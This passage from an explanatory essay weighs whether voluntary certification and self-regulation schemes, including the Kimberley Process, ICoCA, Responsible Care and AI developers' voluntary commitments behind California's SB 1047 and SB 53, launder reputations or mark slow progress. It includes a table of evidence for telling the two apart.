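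In 2019 Shamiso Mtisi of the Civil Society Coalition criticised the Kimberley Process's "tendency to pretend being something broader and more effective" than it was, IPIS reported. The coalition also complained that governments had no answer to sellers who marketed synthetic diamonds as ethically superior. That competition gives sellers of mined diamonds a commercial reason to keep describing their stones in reassuring terms.

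The charge of laundering reputations is harder to prove against security firms. A certificate that covers a company's procedures in three countries is misleading only if someone presents it as proof of good conduct everywhere, and there is no well-documented case of a firm answering an allegation of abuse that way. Fewer than half of ICoCA's member companies hold its certificate, though, so buyers can mislead themselves if they treat membership as certification and don't ask about a firm's status. There also seems to be no study comparing the conduct of certified and uncertified guards, so the most important question, whether certified guards behave better, remains unanswered.

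### Is a weak scheme better than none?

Defenders reply that a weak scheme can be a step towards law. Senator Wiener's office said California's 2025 act, SB 53, "codifies these voluntary commitments". Despite their findings, Berliner and Prakash hope the Global Compact will become the basis for a stronger programme. They note that the Compact has shortened the time a member can go without reporting and expelled more companies for failing to report.

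A public promise also gives critics something to measure a company against. Supporters of SB 1047 argued that the bill mostly required what developers had already promised at the White House and in Seoul, and would make them prove they were doing it. Research can also push a scheme to improve. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his research with Lenox for directly helping to reform Responsible Care. But the disappointing results from studies of the scheme's audits show that a reform can answer critics without changing how the average member behaves.

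Where no regulator supervises armed guards, a client who rejects an imperfect certificate may have no certificate to rely on. A weak scheme may also lead companies that never join it to improve. King and Lenox found that the chemical industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, while members of Responsible Care improved no faster than before. One explanation they offer is that Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it.

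But a weak certificate is worse than none if it replaces a better check. A mining company that would have called a security firm's former clients may not bother once it sees a certificate. In the lax-test example, the company would give up useful information for half a percentage point.

### Telling laundering from slow progress

A scheme that is slowly improving and one that launders reputations can look alike for years. Four kinds of evidence help to separate them.

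| What to examine | Suggests slow progress | Suggests laundering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants and members | The scheme refuses or removes some, and names them | Nearly everyone passes and stays |
| Conduct after joining | Members improve more than similar outsiders | Only their policies and reports improve |
| Advertising | Sellers describe what the test covers | Sellers claim more than anyone tested |
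| Proposals to make the promise law | Members support them, or object to details | Members cite the promise as a reason to reject them |

The last row is the easiest to check because companies do some of their lobbying in public. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported SB 53, while CalChamber and CCIA opposed it unless it was amended. Both groups had cited their members' voluntary commitments when they opposed SB 1047, and CCIA had said it would support similar measures in a California bill. An objection to details can be sincere, so one such episode proves little. There is more reason for suspicion if a group praises the same promises year after year but doesn't accept any version of the law.
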